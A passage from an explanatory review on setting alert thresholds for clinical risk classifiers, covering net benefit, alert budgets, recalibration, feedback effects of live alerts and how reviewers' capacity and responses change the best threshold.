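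Even a correct alert can be followed by harm, so C_FN should be the extra harm of a miss compared with a hit. Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019), in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, illustrate this with a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is cancerous. They measure harm as the percentage of patients who die or suffer severe illness, and put it at 95 for a missed cancer, 15 for a cancer that doctors find and treat, and 5 for unnecessary surgery on a benign tumour. The extra harm of missing a cancer is therefore 80, which is 16 times the harm of unnecessary surgery, and the threshold is 5/(5 + 80), or about 6%.

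In the study data, 41% of patients had cancer, and a threshold of 31% produced the fewest errors. Per 1,000 patients, a 6% threshold finds about 41 more cancers than the 31% threshold but leads to about 140 more unnecessary operations. This is three to four unnecessary operations per extra cancer found, far fewer than the 16 that would be acceptable under the cost estimates.

Net benefit uses the same reasoning to compare thresholds or classifiers. It subtracts false alarms from hits after scaling them down by the exchange rate:

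net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t)

Here TP is the number of hits, FP the number of false alarms, n the number of cases scored, and t the lowest probability at which a case is worth flagging. At t = 5%, the last fraction is 1/19, so 19 false alarms cancel out one hit. Multiplying the result by n gives the number of hits left after this deduction. For the 60% row, that is 120 − 395/19, or about 99. The table gives the same calculation for other rows and exchange rates:

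| | One case worth 10 false alarms (t = 9.1%) | Worth 19 (t = 5%) | Worth 50 (t = 2%) | Worth 100 (t = 1%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% sensitivity | 81 | 99 | 112 | 116 |
| 80% sensitivity | 39 | 96 | 136 | 148 |
| 95% sensitivity | −164 | 4 | 119 | 155 |
| Flag everyone | −780 | −316 | 4 | 102 |
| Flag no one | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The 60% row is best if a case is worth up to about 20 false alarms, the 80% row is best from there to about 78, and the 95% row is best above that. At an exchange rate of 19 false alarms per case, the 60% and 80% rows have almost the same net benefit, although the 80% row would take 71 more hours of review. Net benefit reflects those hours only if whoever set the exchange rate took them into account.

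### Who sets the exchange rate

The classifier's developers can't determine from their data how many false positives are worth accepting to find one real case. Wynants and colleagues suggest asking people for the largest number they would accept, and using the highest and lowest sensible answers as a range. For ovarian cancer, a cautious person might accept 99 unnecessary operations per cancer found, which gives a threshold of 1%. For severe illness the threshold rarely exceeds 50%, because a missed case usually does more harm than a false positive.

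Patients, doctors and managers may prefer different thresholds. Wynants and colleagues note that doctors tend to weigh benefits and harms differently from patients, and that the patients' view matters more. A false positive also does more harm when waiting lists are long, because it delays care for someone who needs it. Expert bodies disagree too. In 2013, two American heart associations lowered the risk threshold for recommending preventive treatment for heart disease, and a national task force later issued guidance with a higher one.

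A hospital choosing a threshold has to weigh reviewers' time against the health of patients, who bear most of the harm when a case is missed. This tradeoff can be easier to discuss if the number of false alarms accepted per additional case found is converted into review time. If each alert takes five minutes to check, accepting 19 false alarms to find one more case means spending 100 minutes, including the time to check the true alert. Accepting 50 means spending more than four hours.

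If people can't agree on a rate, a decision curve shows how much the disagreement matters. It plots net benefit against t, assuming that the system flags every case with a score of at least t. In the example, net benefit would be about 104 hits at t = 5% and 137 at t = 2%, slightly above the best rows in the table because the system could use thresholds between those rows. *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers* also plots the net benefit of treating everyone and of treating no one, since a classifier is useful only at values of t where its net benefit is higher than both.

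The range of t should match the decision. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* plots values from 5% to 95% but bases its conclusions on 5% to 30%, the range it presents as relevant to sending a sample for expert review. A missed cancer counts as much as 19 unnecessary reviews when t is 5%, and as much as about 2.3 when t is 30%.

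Decision curves are a good way to compare classifiers when people value errors differently. But the net benefit they plot gives every false alarm the same weight, whether it is the day's first or its five-hundredth, and assumes that reviewers act on true alerts. Choosing a threshold that accounts for reviewers' capacity and responses requires a different calculation.

### Alert budgets and minimum precision

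An alert budget is the number of alerts that reviewers have agreed to handle per day or shift. To meet it, a hospital ranks past cases by score and sets the threshold so that the number of cases above it fits the budget. The hospital doesn't need to know which past cases had the condition being detected, so it can work out this threshold within days of installing a classifier.

A budget limits the workload but doesn't ensure that the work is worthwhile. If the base rate in the example were 0.1%, the 500 highest-scoring cases would include only about 6 real ones. A hospital may therefore want a minimum precision as well.

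Martin-Loeches and Cai (2026), in *From Sentiment to Signal*, propose that intensive care staff agree both limits before anyone trains the model. The system they have in mind would flag patients whose written notes suggest a different level of risk from their measurements. They give an invented example:

1. A 20-bed unit scores each patient six times a day, which makes 120 scores.
2. If 5% of scores trigger an alert, staff get six alerts a day, or about 2,190 a year. At a precision of 20%, about five of the six need no action.
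3. Staff say they will accept at most two alerts a day, of which at least one in three must need action.
4. The system can therefore alert on no more than 1.7% of scores, with a precision of at least 33%.

Agreeing on the limits early gives developers a clearer goal, to find as many deteriorating patients as possible at a fixed alert rate, and makes it harder for them to choose a threshold afterwards that makes their model look good. Martin-Loeches and Cai stress that their numbers are only illustrations and that acceptable limits depend on staffing, the urgency of the condition, whether the alert interrupts people and how much harm a missed case would do. They expect limits to differ between units and to change with experience. Nobody has yet tested the proposal on a ward.

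A classifier may be unable to meet the limits without missing most cases. In the example, a minimum precision of 33% would allow only about 283 alerts, which would include 94 of the 200 real cases. A budget of 500 alerts would then make no difference, because precision would fall below the minimum well before the 500th alert.

*Partial VOROS* (Ratigan, Heuton and colleagues, 2025) draws the minimum precision and the maximum number of alerts as straight lines on the ROC plot. A threshold is acceptable if its point lies above the precision line and below the alert line. When the condition is rare or the required precision is high, the precision line rules out most of the plot. The paper compares classifiers only within the acceptable region, over a range of assumptions about how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. Tests on hospital records suggest that its measure can rank alert systems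 better than the usual measures.

Ratigan and colleagues cite a survey in which critical care doctors in South Korea said their biggest concern about early warning systems was too many false positives. The median doctor wanted a precision of at least 28.5%. None of the three rows in the example reaches that, and a threshold that did would find only about 53% of real cases. Doctors answering such a survey may not realise how many missed cases their answer implies, so it would be better to ask them about precision and missed cases together.

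### Training a classifier to meet a minimum precision

Developers usually train a classifier first and pick a threshold afterwards. Training typically minimises a quantity called cross-entropy, which rewards accurate probabilities for all cases and does not treat false alarms differently from other mistakes. Moving the threshold then selects a point on an ROC curve that training has already fixed.

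Rath and Hughes (2022), in *Optimizing Early Warning Classifiers to Control False Alarms*, limit false alarms during training. Their method looks for the classifier with the highest sensitivity among those whose precision is at least a chosen value, α. A precision of at least α means at least α/(1 − α) hits per false alarm, so a minimum of 90% requires at least nine.

Counts of hits and false alarms are hard to use directly in training, which works by making many tiny adjustments and checking whether each one helps. A tiny adjustment rarely moves a case across the threshold, so the counts usually don't change and can't guide the next adjustment. Rath and Hughes replace the counts with smooth approximations that change a little with every adjustment, and add a penalty whenever precision falls short. An earlier method also used approximations, but they were so loose that the estimated number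 of hits could be negative.

They tested the method on predicting deaths in two sets of hospital records, with 34,472 and 72,670 stays, in which 8% to 10% of patients died. When precision had to be at least 90%, it improved sensitivity by 3% to 15% over the alternatives.

The gain is possible because the method can produce a different ROC curve. A classifier trained to reach 90% precision can give up accuracy in the middle of the risk range, where it would never send an alert, to get better at recognising the most obvious cases. In the 10,000-case example, raising the threshold until precision reached 90% would flag only about 8 of the 200 real cases. Training for that precision might find more of them, but a classifier can only separate cases that differ in the data it receives.

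This approach is also less flexible. A hospital can move a threshold in minutes, but a classifier trained for a minimum precision may need retraining if staff change that minimum or the base rate shifts. Its scores may also be uncalibrated, in which case the cost formula would not apply.

### Thresholds learned from past decisions

Another approach is to infer the threshold from what clinicians already do. In *Learning decision thresholds for risk stratification models from aggregate clinician behavior*, Patel, Steinberg and colleagues (2021) tried this with prescriptions for statins, which lower cholesterol. They used records of 4,705 Stanford patients from 2009 to 2013, before the release of a standard formula for ten-year risk of heart disease and stroke.

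They calculated each patient's risk with the later formula, then fitted a curve showing how the chance of a prescription rose with risk. The curve reached 50% at a risk of 23.0%, which they interpret as the point where doctors are undecided. They set a second threshold at a risk of 3.6%, where the chance of a prescription equalled the overall prescription rate of 22.2%. These two learned thresholds lie near the ends of the range of guideline cut-offs, which are 5%, 7.5% and 20%. Among 23,291 patients seen after the formula's release, the learned thresholds were almost the same, at 3.9% and 23.7%.

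The method doesn't require putting a number on the harm of each error, and it works even if nobody has used a risk score before. But the two thresholds differ by a factor of six, and the data can't show which to use. The curve also predicted prescriptions only slightly better than assuming a 22.2% chance for everyone, with an average squared error (the Brier score) of 0.159 compared with about 0.173. Most of the variation in prescribing therefore had little to do with the calculated risk.

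The main objection is that the method copies past practice, including its mistakes. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that doctors may not know the latest evidence or may undertreat some groups of patients, and that a hospital that adopted the learned threshold could make those habits permanent. They see the learned threshold mainly as a reference point for judging a proposed threshold, or for checking whether doctors treat patients with the same risk differently depending on their group. That check can mislead if the formula underestimates risk in one group, because doctors will then appear to use a different threshold for that group.

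Doctors need stronger evidence to prescribe a drug than to check on a patient, so a threshold learned from treatment decisions will usually be too high for an alert that only prompts a check. For such alerts, the method would need records of when staff chose to check on patients, which hospitals may not keep. In the 10,000-case example, the method would pick the 60% row if staff had checked half of the patients with a risk of about 8%.

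### Six thresholds for one risk model

Mittman, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What constitutes high risk for venous thromboembolism?*, compared several of these methods on 47,889 patients at ten Cleveland Clinic hospitals. The decision was whether to give patients a drug that prevents blood clots but can cause bleeding. Guidelines recommend the drug for patients at high risk but do not specify what probability counts as high.

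| Source of the threshold | Risk of a clot | Patients above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Survey of 214 doctors | 5.4% | 3% |
| Cut-off of an older points-based score | 1.5% | 19% |
| Doctors' past prescribing | 1.25% | 26% |
| Cost-effectiveness | 1.0% | 30% |
| Youden's index | 0.9% | 35% |
| Any net benefit to health, whatever the cost | 0.3% | 100% |

Four of the thresholds lie between 0.9% and 1.5%, which Mittman and colleagues consider a reasonable range. Even within that range, the share of patients treated nearly doubles as the threshold falls. Lowering it further adds little benefit, since going from 0.9% to treating everyone eligible would mean treating about 1,035 more patients for each additional clot or major bleed prevented.

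The close agreement between the threshold from Youden's index and the cost-effectiveness threshold is probably a coincidence. With calibrated scores, Youden's index is highest at a threshold equal to the base rate, and about 1% of these patients had a clot. If clots had been five times as common, that threshold would have risen to about 5%, although the drug's costs and benefits for a patient at any given risk would not have changed.

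Doctors' stated threshold was also about four times the one inferred from their prescribing. *A new method for determining physician decision thresholds using empiric, uncertain recommendations* cites earlier evidence of the same mismatch. A hospital that based its threshold on a survey would treat about one patient in 30, while one that inferred it from prescriptions would treat about one in four.

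Neither figure is very reliable. The survey's 5.4% comes from asking doctors how many patients they would treat to prevent one clot, but the published formula converts their median answer of 50 to about 4.3%. The prescribing figure is hard to reconcile with doctors giving the drug to 61% of patients. If only 26% of patients were above the point where half receive it, doctors must have treated nearly everyone above that point and nearly half of those below it. A smooth curve fitted to the data would be unlikely to show such a sudden jump.

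### Testing a threshold before it goes live

A hospital has to test the threshold on its own patients whichever method it uses, because the right threshold for the second Epic sepsis model ranged from 14 to 37 across sites. Thresholds chosen on small datasets are also unstable, and Wynants and colleagues warn that another sample from the same population could give a different threshold. Developers should therefore choose the threshold on one set of cases and measure its performance on another.

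A threshold chosen to give a certain alert load may give a different one on new data. *Optimal Stratified Allocation for Rare-Event Onset Forecasting in Dependent Sequences (2026)* describes a model that warns of rare episodes in financial securities. The researchers chose thresholds to give 0.5, 1 or 2 false alerts per security per year, then applied them unchanged to new data. The actual rates were 0.61, 1.03 and 1.64. The strictest threshold gave about a fifth more false alerts than planned, and the most lenient gave about a fifth fewer.

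A silent trial sends no alerts, but staff can count how many each threshold would have produced. Once the outcomes are known, they can also calculate sensitivity and precision. The alert count becomes reliable much sooner. After 1,000 cases in the 10,000-case example, the threshold in the 80% row would have produced about 137 alerts, and the count would rarely fall outside 115 to 160 by chance. But only about 20 of the 1,000 cases would be real. If the system flagged 16 of them, the true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 56% to 94%. Measuring sensitivity to within five percentage points would take around 12,500 cases.

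A silent trial can also show when alerts would arrive. In the Boston-area evaluation of the second Epic model, Tuttle and colleagues found that 13.6% of predictions in the first two hours of a stay reached the threshold of 25, compared with 1.7% to 2.9% later in the stay. Staff who planned for the average rate would be unprepared for the burst at admission. Delaying the first alert might help more than raising the threshold for the whole stay, though it would also delay warnings for patients who arrive seriously ill.

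Local data may show that the scores are wrong. Suppose a hospital wants to flag patients with a risk of at least 5%, but its base rate is 1% and the model was calibrated for 2%. If the scores of patients with the condition, and of those without it, are distributed as they were in the calibration data, a patient who scores 0.05 has a risk of about 2.5%. The hospital can convert each score into the correct local probability and keep the 5% threshold, or it can flag the same patients by leaving the scores alone and raising the threshold to about 0.096.

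Recalibration of this kind keeps patients in the same order, so it can't improve the ROC curve. It also makes no difference to a hospital that uses an alert budget, since the 500 highest-scoring cases stay the same. It matters when staff read the score as a probability or when the threshold comes from a formula that weighs false alarms against missed cases.

### When the patient mix shifts

A threshold can become unsuitable even if nobody changes the software. In the study of 24 American hospitals, Wong and colleagues found that sepsis alerts kept rising beyond the third week after the first COVID-19 cases. By the fifth week, the same threshold produced 1,504 alerts a day, up from 953 three weeks before the first case, and 23% of patients triggered one. The share of patients triggering alerts rose at most of the larger hospitals, while smaller ones varied more.

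The right response to the increase in alerts depends on its cause and on the method used to choose the threshold. To keep to 953 alerts a day in the third week, the hospitals would have had to raise the threshold until 14% of patients triggered an alert instead of 21%. Under a cost rule, they would have kept the same threshold if the remaining patients really were at higher risk, because each alert would have been as worthwhile as before. If COVID-19 had raised the scores of patients without sepsis, the hospitals should have recalibrated the model.

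The study doesn't show which response was right because it lacks accuracy figures. Wong and colleagues also note that even correct alerts might not have helped, because many hospitals had designed their response for bacterial sepsis. When the University of Michigan paused its alerts, it stopped the extra work immediately but also lost any true warnings. The researchers argue that hospitals using these systems need to be able to assess and disable alerts quickly.

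Changes in record-keeping can have a similar effect. Martin-Loeches and Cai warn that a model trained on notes written by people may behave differently once hospitals use software to write or summarise them. Scores could then shift for every patient on a ward even though nobody's health had changed. They recommend agreeing in advance how large a calibration error will trigger recalibration. They would also suspend their proposed system's alerts if the distribution of scores shifted without a matching change in the number of patients who deteriorate.

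### How alerts distort the data used for retuning

To revise a threshold, a hospital needs to know which past alerts were correct. But once alerts are live, they affect what happens to patients and what doctors record, so the records no longer show what would have happened without the alerts.

Suppose the hospital uses the threshold in the 80% row, and prompt treatment prevents the condition in 40 of the 160 patients with true alerts. Those 40 have no record of the condition, so their alerts count as false alarms. Measured sensitivity falls from 80% to 75% and precision from 12% to 9%. The classifier appears to have got worse because its alerts led to successful treatment. If the hospital responds by raising the threshold, the classifier may stop flagging the patients it was helping. A model retrained on these records could also learn to rate similar patients as low risk.

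Alerts can also distort the measurements in the opposite direction, because the antibiotics and cultures they prompt can help a patient meet the definition of sepsis. If that happened after 60 of the 1,209 false alarms, measured sensitivity would rise to 85% and precision to 16%, so the classifier would appear better because it had caused unnecessary treatment. If both distortions occurred together, they could partly cancel out, and the measured figures could look normal.

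Alerts can also influence inputs that clinicians create, such as notes and prescriptions. In the first Epic model, for instance, an alert that prompts an antibiotic order could raise the same patient's later scores. *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, a post by researchers about their own work, distinguishes data that clinicians create from direct measurements of the patient, such as heart traces.

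Martin-Loeches and Cai recommend defining the outcome by physical changes that paperwork can't create, such as a sustained fall in blood pressure. If a study counts a treatment as an outcome, they recommend also requiring a physical sign and reporting those cases separately. This reduces the number of false cases but not the number of cases that treatment prevents, because good treatment also stops blood pressure from falling.

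Records from a silent trial avoid both problems, since no alert has influenced them, but they go out of date as patients and treatments change. A hospital could collect new records by withholding alerts for a small random sample of patients, then compare their outcomes with everyone else's. This would give the clearest answer, but staff would receive no warning about some patients the system had flagged as at risk, which is hard to justify once staff believe the alerts help.

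## Fitting the threshold to reviewers' capacity and responses

Cost rules and alert budgets don't account for how reviewers respond to alerts. A hospital can instead choose a threshold that fits both reviewers' workload and their responses.

### A detector followed by a human monitor

Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, analysed flight decks, power-plant control rooms and automated factories as pairs of detectors working in sequence:

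1. An automated monitor compares incoming data with what it expects and gives an alert if the evidence reaches its threshold.
2. A human operator turns from other work to look at the data.
3. The operator confirms or rejects the alert and takes any action needed.

If the operator looks only at flagged cases, the error rates of the pair are simple products:

sensitivity of the pair = detector's sensitivity × share of true alerts acted on

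false positive rate of the pair = detector's false positive rate × share of false alerts acted on

Moving the threshold changes the first factor in each formula directly. It can also change the second, because an operator who gets more alerts has less time for each one and may come to expect them to be false.

In Sorkin and Woods's analysis, how well a detector and its human operator performed as a pair depended heavily on how the detector's threshold fitted the operator's way of monitoring. Designers usually chose the threshold that best balanced the errors of the detector alone, which was not the best threshold for the pair. The analysis suggested that designers could improve the pair's performance a lot by taking the operator's workload into account. Wickens and Colcombe summarise the analysis as showing that the pair may outperform an unaided human only when the detector's false alarm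 rate is fairly low.

The analysis also accounts for the operator and the alarm system making the same mistakes. An operator who checks an alert against the faulty sensor that triggered it will often confirm the error, while one who can examine the equipment directly is more likely to catch it.

### How the response changes the best threshold

In the 10,000-case example, with 200 real cases, much depends on how reviewers respond to alerts. They might act on 80% of alerts whatever the precision, or they might match their response rate to the precision, as many participants in the laboratory experiments did, and act on 23% of alerts when 23% are true. Both scenarios assume that reviewers can't tell true alerts from false ones.

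| | 60% sensitivity | 80% sensitivity | 95% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| True alerts | 120 | 160 | 190 |
| Precision | 23% | 12% | 5% |
| Real cases acted on, 80% response | 96 | 128 | 152 |
| Real cases acted on, matching | 28 | 19 | 10 |

The lowest of the three thresholds is best with a constant response but worst with matching. Reviewers who match respond to more alerts as the threshold falls (120, 160 and 190 in total), but they choose them at random from a set that contains more and more false alarms.

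Even the best possible threshold helps little when reviewers match their response rate to the share of alerts that are true. That threshold would be stricter than any of the three, with a sensitivity of about 40%, and would produce about 200 alerts, of which 80 are true. Reviewers would act on 32 of the 200 real cases. A hospital with such reviewers would gain far more by changing how they respond to alerts than by adjusting the threshold.

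Most reviewers probably fall between the two rules. Raising sensitivity from 60% to 80% increases the number of true alerts by a third, so reviewers act on more true cases as long as the share of true alerts they act on falls by less than a quarter. If they act on 80% of true alerts at the strictest threshold, they reach 96 cases. To reach more, they need to act on more than 60% of true alerts at the middle threshold or more than 51% at the lowest.

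A hospital therefore needs to measure how the share of true alerts that its own staff act on changes with the threshold. The overall response rate can't replace this measurement, because it also falls when staff correctly dismiss more false alarms, as the air traffic controllers seem to have done.

A hospital could measure the curve by using a strict threshold on some wards and a lenient one on others, then swapping them. It would compare how often staff act on alerts under each threshold, counting only patients who have the condition and score above both. These patients trigger an alert under either setting, so a difference in response would suggest that the surrounding alerts had changed how staff respond.

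### An experiment in which the stricter system missed less

An experiment with the simulated chemical plant described earlier found this kind of reversal. The 60 students who took part could not check the alarms, and 30% of the containers were faulty. One group had a lenient system with a precision of 43%, and another had a strict system with 69%. Both systems had a d′ of 1.7, which implies that the lenient one flagged about 29 of every 30 faulty containers and the strict one about 22.

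The students with the strict system nevertheless missed fewer faulty containers. They responded to nearly all their alarms, while most students with the lenient system responded to only some. The researchers had included the strict system only as a control and had not expected it to do best.

The pilots in Wickens and Colcombe's simulated cockpit did better with the lower threshold, but 72% of their alerts were still correct and they could look at the traffic themselves. The two results are compatible if a lower threshold becomes harmful mainly when it makes precision poor and people can't check the alerts.

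The result has the same limits as those of the earlier plant experiments, because both errors carried equal penalties and faults were frequent. Comparing totals can also hide a drawback of the strict threshold, which is that the students could not catch the 8 faulty containers the system did not flag, however diligent they were. The researchers thought strict thresholds might suit medicine, where a later score can often reveal a developing condition, though with some delay.

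### A model of blood pressure alarms

A mathematical model of alarms for low systolic blood pressure, the higher of the two numbers in a reading, uses the matching assumption. It predicts that clinicians would respond to 8.6% of alarms at a threshold of 90 mm Hg. Under the model's assumptions, the best threshold is 77 mm Hg.

These numbers are predictions, and nobody observed clinicians ignoring 91% of their blood pressure alarms. The model sets the response rate equal to the alarm's perceived reliability, so the 8.6% mostly reflects how few alarms are predicted to be true. The prediction also depends on this matching holding well below 25%, the lowest precision that Bliss and colleagues tested.

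The assumption does not hold at all where hospital rules make responses compulsory, as at the two Brisbane hospitals. In such hospitals, lowering the threshold to 77 would mainly delay help for patients whose pressure had fallen to between 77 and 90. The model gives hospitals good reason to find out how staff respond to these alarms before deciding whether to change the threshold.

### Idle capacity and crowding-out

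Staff may be willing to respond to every alert but lack the time. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* models this situation, with three steps between a score and a service:

1. An algorithm ranks people by risk and flags those above a threshold.
2. Flagged people are more likely than others to request the service, but some ignore the prompt and some unflagged people ask anyway. In a hospital, the equivalent of a request is a prompt to check a patient, which can come from an alert or a colleague.
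3. Staff have a fixed number of places. If requests exceed places, staff choose among the requests at random.

The goal is to serve as many real cases as possible. Flagging too few people leaves places empty, while flagging too many lets people with little need take places from people with more. The paper calls this second problem cannibalization.

The paper's example has 100 people, with scores spread evenly from 0 to 1. Each score is the person's true chance of needing the service. The chance of a request is 10% for unflagged people and 60% for flagged ones. Working through these assumptions gives the following averages:

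| Share flagged | Requests | Share of requests that are real cases | Real cases served with 40 places | Real cases served with 10 places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 50% | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Top 10% | 15 | 65% | 9.8 | 6.5 |
| Top 30% | 25 | 71% | 17.8 | 7.1 |
| Top 40% | 30 | 70% | 21.0 | 7.0 |
| Top 60% | 40 | 65% | 26.0 | 6.5 |
| Everyone | 60 | 50% | 20.0 | 5.0 |

With 40 places, flagging the top 60% is best because it produces exactly 40 requests. Flagging the top 40% would leave 10 places empty.

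With 10 places, unprompted requests alone would fill the service, but only half of them would be real cases. Flagging the top 30% brings more high-risk people into the queue and raises the share of real cases to 71%. Flagging more people lowers the share again, because the added people are at lower risk.

The general rule is to work out two shares and flag the larger one. The first is the share that fills the available places:

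share flagged = (places / people − unprompted request rate) / increase in request rate from a flag

For 40 places this is (0.4 − 0.1) / 0.5, or 60%. The second is the share at which the average request is most likely to be a real case. In the example, that share is about 30% for any number of places.

The wrong threshold reduces the benefit much more in some conditions than in others. A service that always flagged the top 40% would lose 19% of the achievable benefit with 40 places but only about 1% with 10.

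If only flagged people request the service, the rule is simply to fill the places with the highest-scoring people. This is similar to an alert budget, but the limit applies to responses instead of alerts. A team that has time for 300 checks and acts on 60% of its alerts would need 500 alerts to fill its time.

### The sepsis simulation

The researchers then simulated a sepsis service using the data from the eight New York hospitals. The hospital system was considering alerts based on the second Epic sepsis model. In the simulation, one physician assistant covers 200 patients during an eight-hour shift and has time to check between 10 and 100 of them. A success is a patient with sepsis whom the assistant checks within the shift.

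The researchers compared their rule with two fixed thresholds. One flagged the top 20% of patients, with a sensitivity of 66% and a false positive rate of 19%. The other flagged the top 40%, with a sensitivity of 78% and a false positive rate of 39%. These thresholds achieved up to 40% fewer successes than the best threshold, depending on how many patients the assistant could check. The hospital would have needed about 67% more staff time to make up a 40% shortfall.

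The loss was not always so large. Flagging the top 20% of 200 patients prompts about 40 checks, which is right for an assistant with time for 40. The same threshold causes crowding-out if the assistant has time for only 10, and leaves time unused if the assistant has time for 100.

The simulation also included a model the researchers trained themselves. It had a lower AUROC than Epic's (0.806 against 0.826), but with 10 to 30 checks per shift it led to 13% more successes on average and up to 23% more. The two models' ROC curves cross, as they do for the invented Red and Blue scores, and the researchers' model was better when the system flagged only a small share of patients.

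These results depend heavily on the assumed responses. A clinical collaborator estimated that the assistant would be prompted to check 10% of unflagged patients and 60% of flagged ones, but nobody measured either figure. The simulation shows that capacity can matter a great deal, but the 40% figure is not a measurement of actual losses in hospitals.

### What changes when reviewers put the highest scores first

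Crowding-out happens in the model because staff choose among requests at random. This assumption reasonably describes a first-come, first-served service, but a nurse with a ranked list can start with the highest-ranked requests.

The 10,000-case example shows what the ranking is worth. Suppose reviewers have time for only 300 alerts.

| | 60% sensitivity | 80% sensitivity | 95% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
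| Alerts sent | 515 | 1,369 | 3,731 |
| Real cases found, alerts chosen at random | 70 | 35 | 15 |
| Real cases found, highest scores first | 97 | 97 | 97 |

If reviewers work from the highest score down, they check the same 300 patients at all three thresholds, and the lower thresholds only add alerts that nobody reaches.

*Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* tests this by giving some places to the highest-scoring requests and the rest at random. When all places were assigned by score, flagging everyone could be the best policy, since low-scoring people could no longer take places from others. When some were assigned at random, the two-share rule stayed close to the best threshold. The rule also worked well in the sepsis simulation, except when the assistant could check very few patients. In that case, flagging more patients than the rule suggested worked better.

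The paper also reports that the fixed thresholds lost up to 50% at low capacity even when all places went to patients in order of score. This is hard to explain, because a lower-ranked patient should not displace a higher-ranked one.

Ranking works only if reviewers can see the whole list before they choose. When alerts arrive one at a time, a nurse must decide about the 2 p.m. alert without knowing what will come at 3 p.m., so on most wards some lower-priority alerts will still crowd out higher-priority ones.

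### When more flags weaken the response

The capacity model assumes that a flag has the same effect on behaviour however many people the system flags. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, drop that assumption. They model a judge who sees risk scores for defendants and may follow or ignore the recommendation. In one version, which they call the capacity constraint model, the chance of following it falls as the judge sees a larger share of cases rated high risk:

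chance of following the next recommendation = baseline − f(share of past cases shown as high risk)

The function f increases with the share. Raji and Liu draw on psychology and economics for this idea but do not measure f.

A hypothetical example shows how this changes the choice of threshold. Suppose reviewers' response rate starts at 80% and falls by one percentage point for every percentage point of cases flagged.

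| | 60% sensitivity | 80% sensitivity | 95% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of cases flagged | 5% | 14% | 37% |
| Response to alerts | 75% | 66% | 43% |
| Real cases acted on | 90 | 106 | 81 |

The middle threshold is now the best. The lowest was best under a constant response and the highest was best under matching, so each of the three assumptions about reviewers leads to a different threshold for the same classifier.

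Another version, the low trust model, assumes that the response falls as the share of past predictions that were wrong rises. When a condition is rare, lowering the threshold increases both the number of flags and the number of errors, so a threshold change alone may not show which model is right. A surge of seriously ill patients would be a better test, because alerts would increase without necessarily becoming less accurate. The capacity constraint model predicts a weaker response during such a surge, while the low trust model predicts one only if the error rate also rises.

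Raji and Liu's main concern is the effect on experiments. In a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, a single judge saw risk scores only for even-numbered cases. If responsiveness depends on the number of high-risk ratings, such a trial can misrepresent how the judge would respond in full use, because the judge sees only about half as many of these ratings during the trial. In the invented example, a trial at the middle threshold that showed alerts for half the patients would expose reviewers to flags on about 7% of cases. Reviewers would act on 73% of those alerts, but on only 66% once the hospital showed alerts for all patients.

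The error could also be in the opposite direction. Raji and Liu describe a third possibility, in which people follow recommendations more often when they see them regularly. A hospital could learn more by assigning whole teams to different alert rates than by randomly hiding some of one team's alerts.

### Graded alarms

A graded alarm shows how likely an alert is to be true. The usual design keeps the low threshold of an ordinary system and adds a higher one. Cases above the higher threshold trigger an "alarm", and cases between the two trigger a "warning".

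If the system in the 10,000-case example used the 60% and 95% thresholds together, it would give 515 alarms with a precision of 23% and 3,216 warnings with a precision of 2%. Reviewers who matched their response to each level would act on about 30 real cases, 28 from the alarms and 2 from the warnings. That is three times the 10 they would act on if all 3,731 alerts looked the same, but only about 2 more than with the strict threshold alone.

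Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested graded alerts in 1988. Participants tracked a target while judging whether a display of four numbers contained a signal, and an automated monitor told them how likely a signal was. The researchers concluded that such alerts can help people divide their attention between tasks without necessarily adding to the load. The experiment had only four participants, and the alerts improved their judgments only when the tracking was difficult.

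Wickens and Colcombe found no such benefit in the simulated cockpit. They added a middle alert level for aircraft that would pass at or just outside the three-mile limit for a conflict. At the neutral threshold, pilots' tracking error was about 7% higher with three levels than with an on-off alert. At the lower threshold, the three-level alert made pilots worse at detecting conflicts when tracking was hard. Pilots learned little from the middle level, because about half of its alerts were real conflicts and the aircraft involved were the hardest to judge.

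Grading worked better in an experiment with 60 participants running the simulated chemical plant. The single-level and graded systems flagged the same containers, but the graded one split its alerts into 16 alarms, of which 14 were true, and 52 less reliable warnings. Half the participants could check an alert before responding.

| | Single-level alerts | Graded: alarms | Graded: warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
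| Acted on, no checking possible | 67% | 99% | 31% |
| Checked, when checking was possible | 92% | 37% | 92% |
| Acted on without a check, when checking was possible | 1% | 63% | 1% |

Participants with graded alerts made fewer wrong decisions when they did not check the alerts. When participants did check, both systems led to similar accuracy, but the graded one left them more time to order chemicals. Grading shifted the cry-wolf effect to the warnings, where ignoring an alert was less likely to mean missing a fault.

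The experiment that compared strict and lenient systems also tested systems with three and four levels. The four-level system produced better decisions overall than the lenient single-level one, but the three-level system's advantage could have been due to chance. Neither did as well as the strict system. Of the 14 students who used the four-level system, 10 ignored most of the lowest warnings, and half responded to nearly all warnings at the next level up, much as they did to full alarms. In effect, they used it much like a system with a single strict threshold.

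A hospital could reasonably prefer the strict threshold in that case, since warnings that nobody answers still take up attention. Grading is more useful if staff sometimes have time for the lower level, such as on a quiet shift, or if the hospital sends the two levels of warning to different people. Grading also does better in the blood pressure model, which predicts that showing how far the pressure has fallen would give clinicians a better chance of rescuing patients when they can respond to only a limited number of alarms.

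Graded warnings also appeal to manufacturers, who may fear blame for an event their system did not flag. A low-level warning counts as flagging the event, even if experienced users have learned to ignore such warnings. The manufacturer can then claim high sensitivity for a system that people use as if its threshold were much higher.

### A second check before the alert reaches the bedside

A hospital can have someone else check alerts before they reach busy staff. At Kaiser Permanente, a large American health system, nurses at a remote site review alerts from the early warning system for deteriorating patients before involving staff at the bedside (Escobar and others, 2020).

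The value of a second check depends on how well the person doing it can tell true alerts from false ones. The Johns Hopkins records give a rough idea of what clinicians achieve with sepsis alerts, since they confirmed 71% of the true alerts they evaluated and about 25% of the false ones. Aljumaily, Abed and Alseelawi (2026), in *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense*, assume a much more accurate security analyst, who confirms 90% of real attacks and only 5% of false alarms. Applying both sets of rates to the middle threshold in the 10,000-case example gives:

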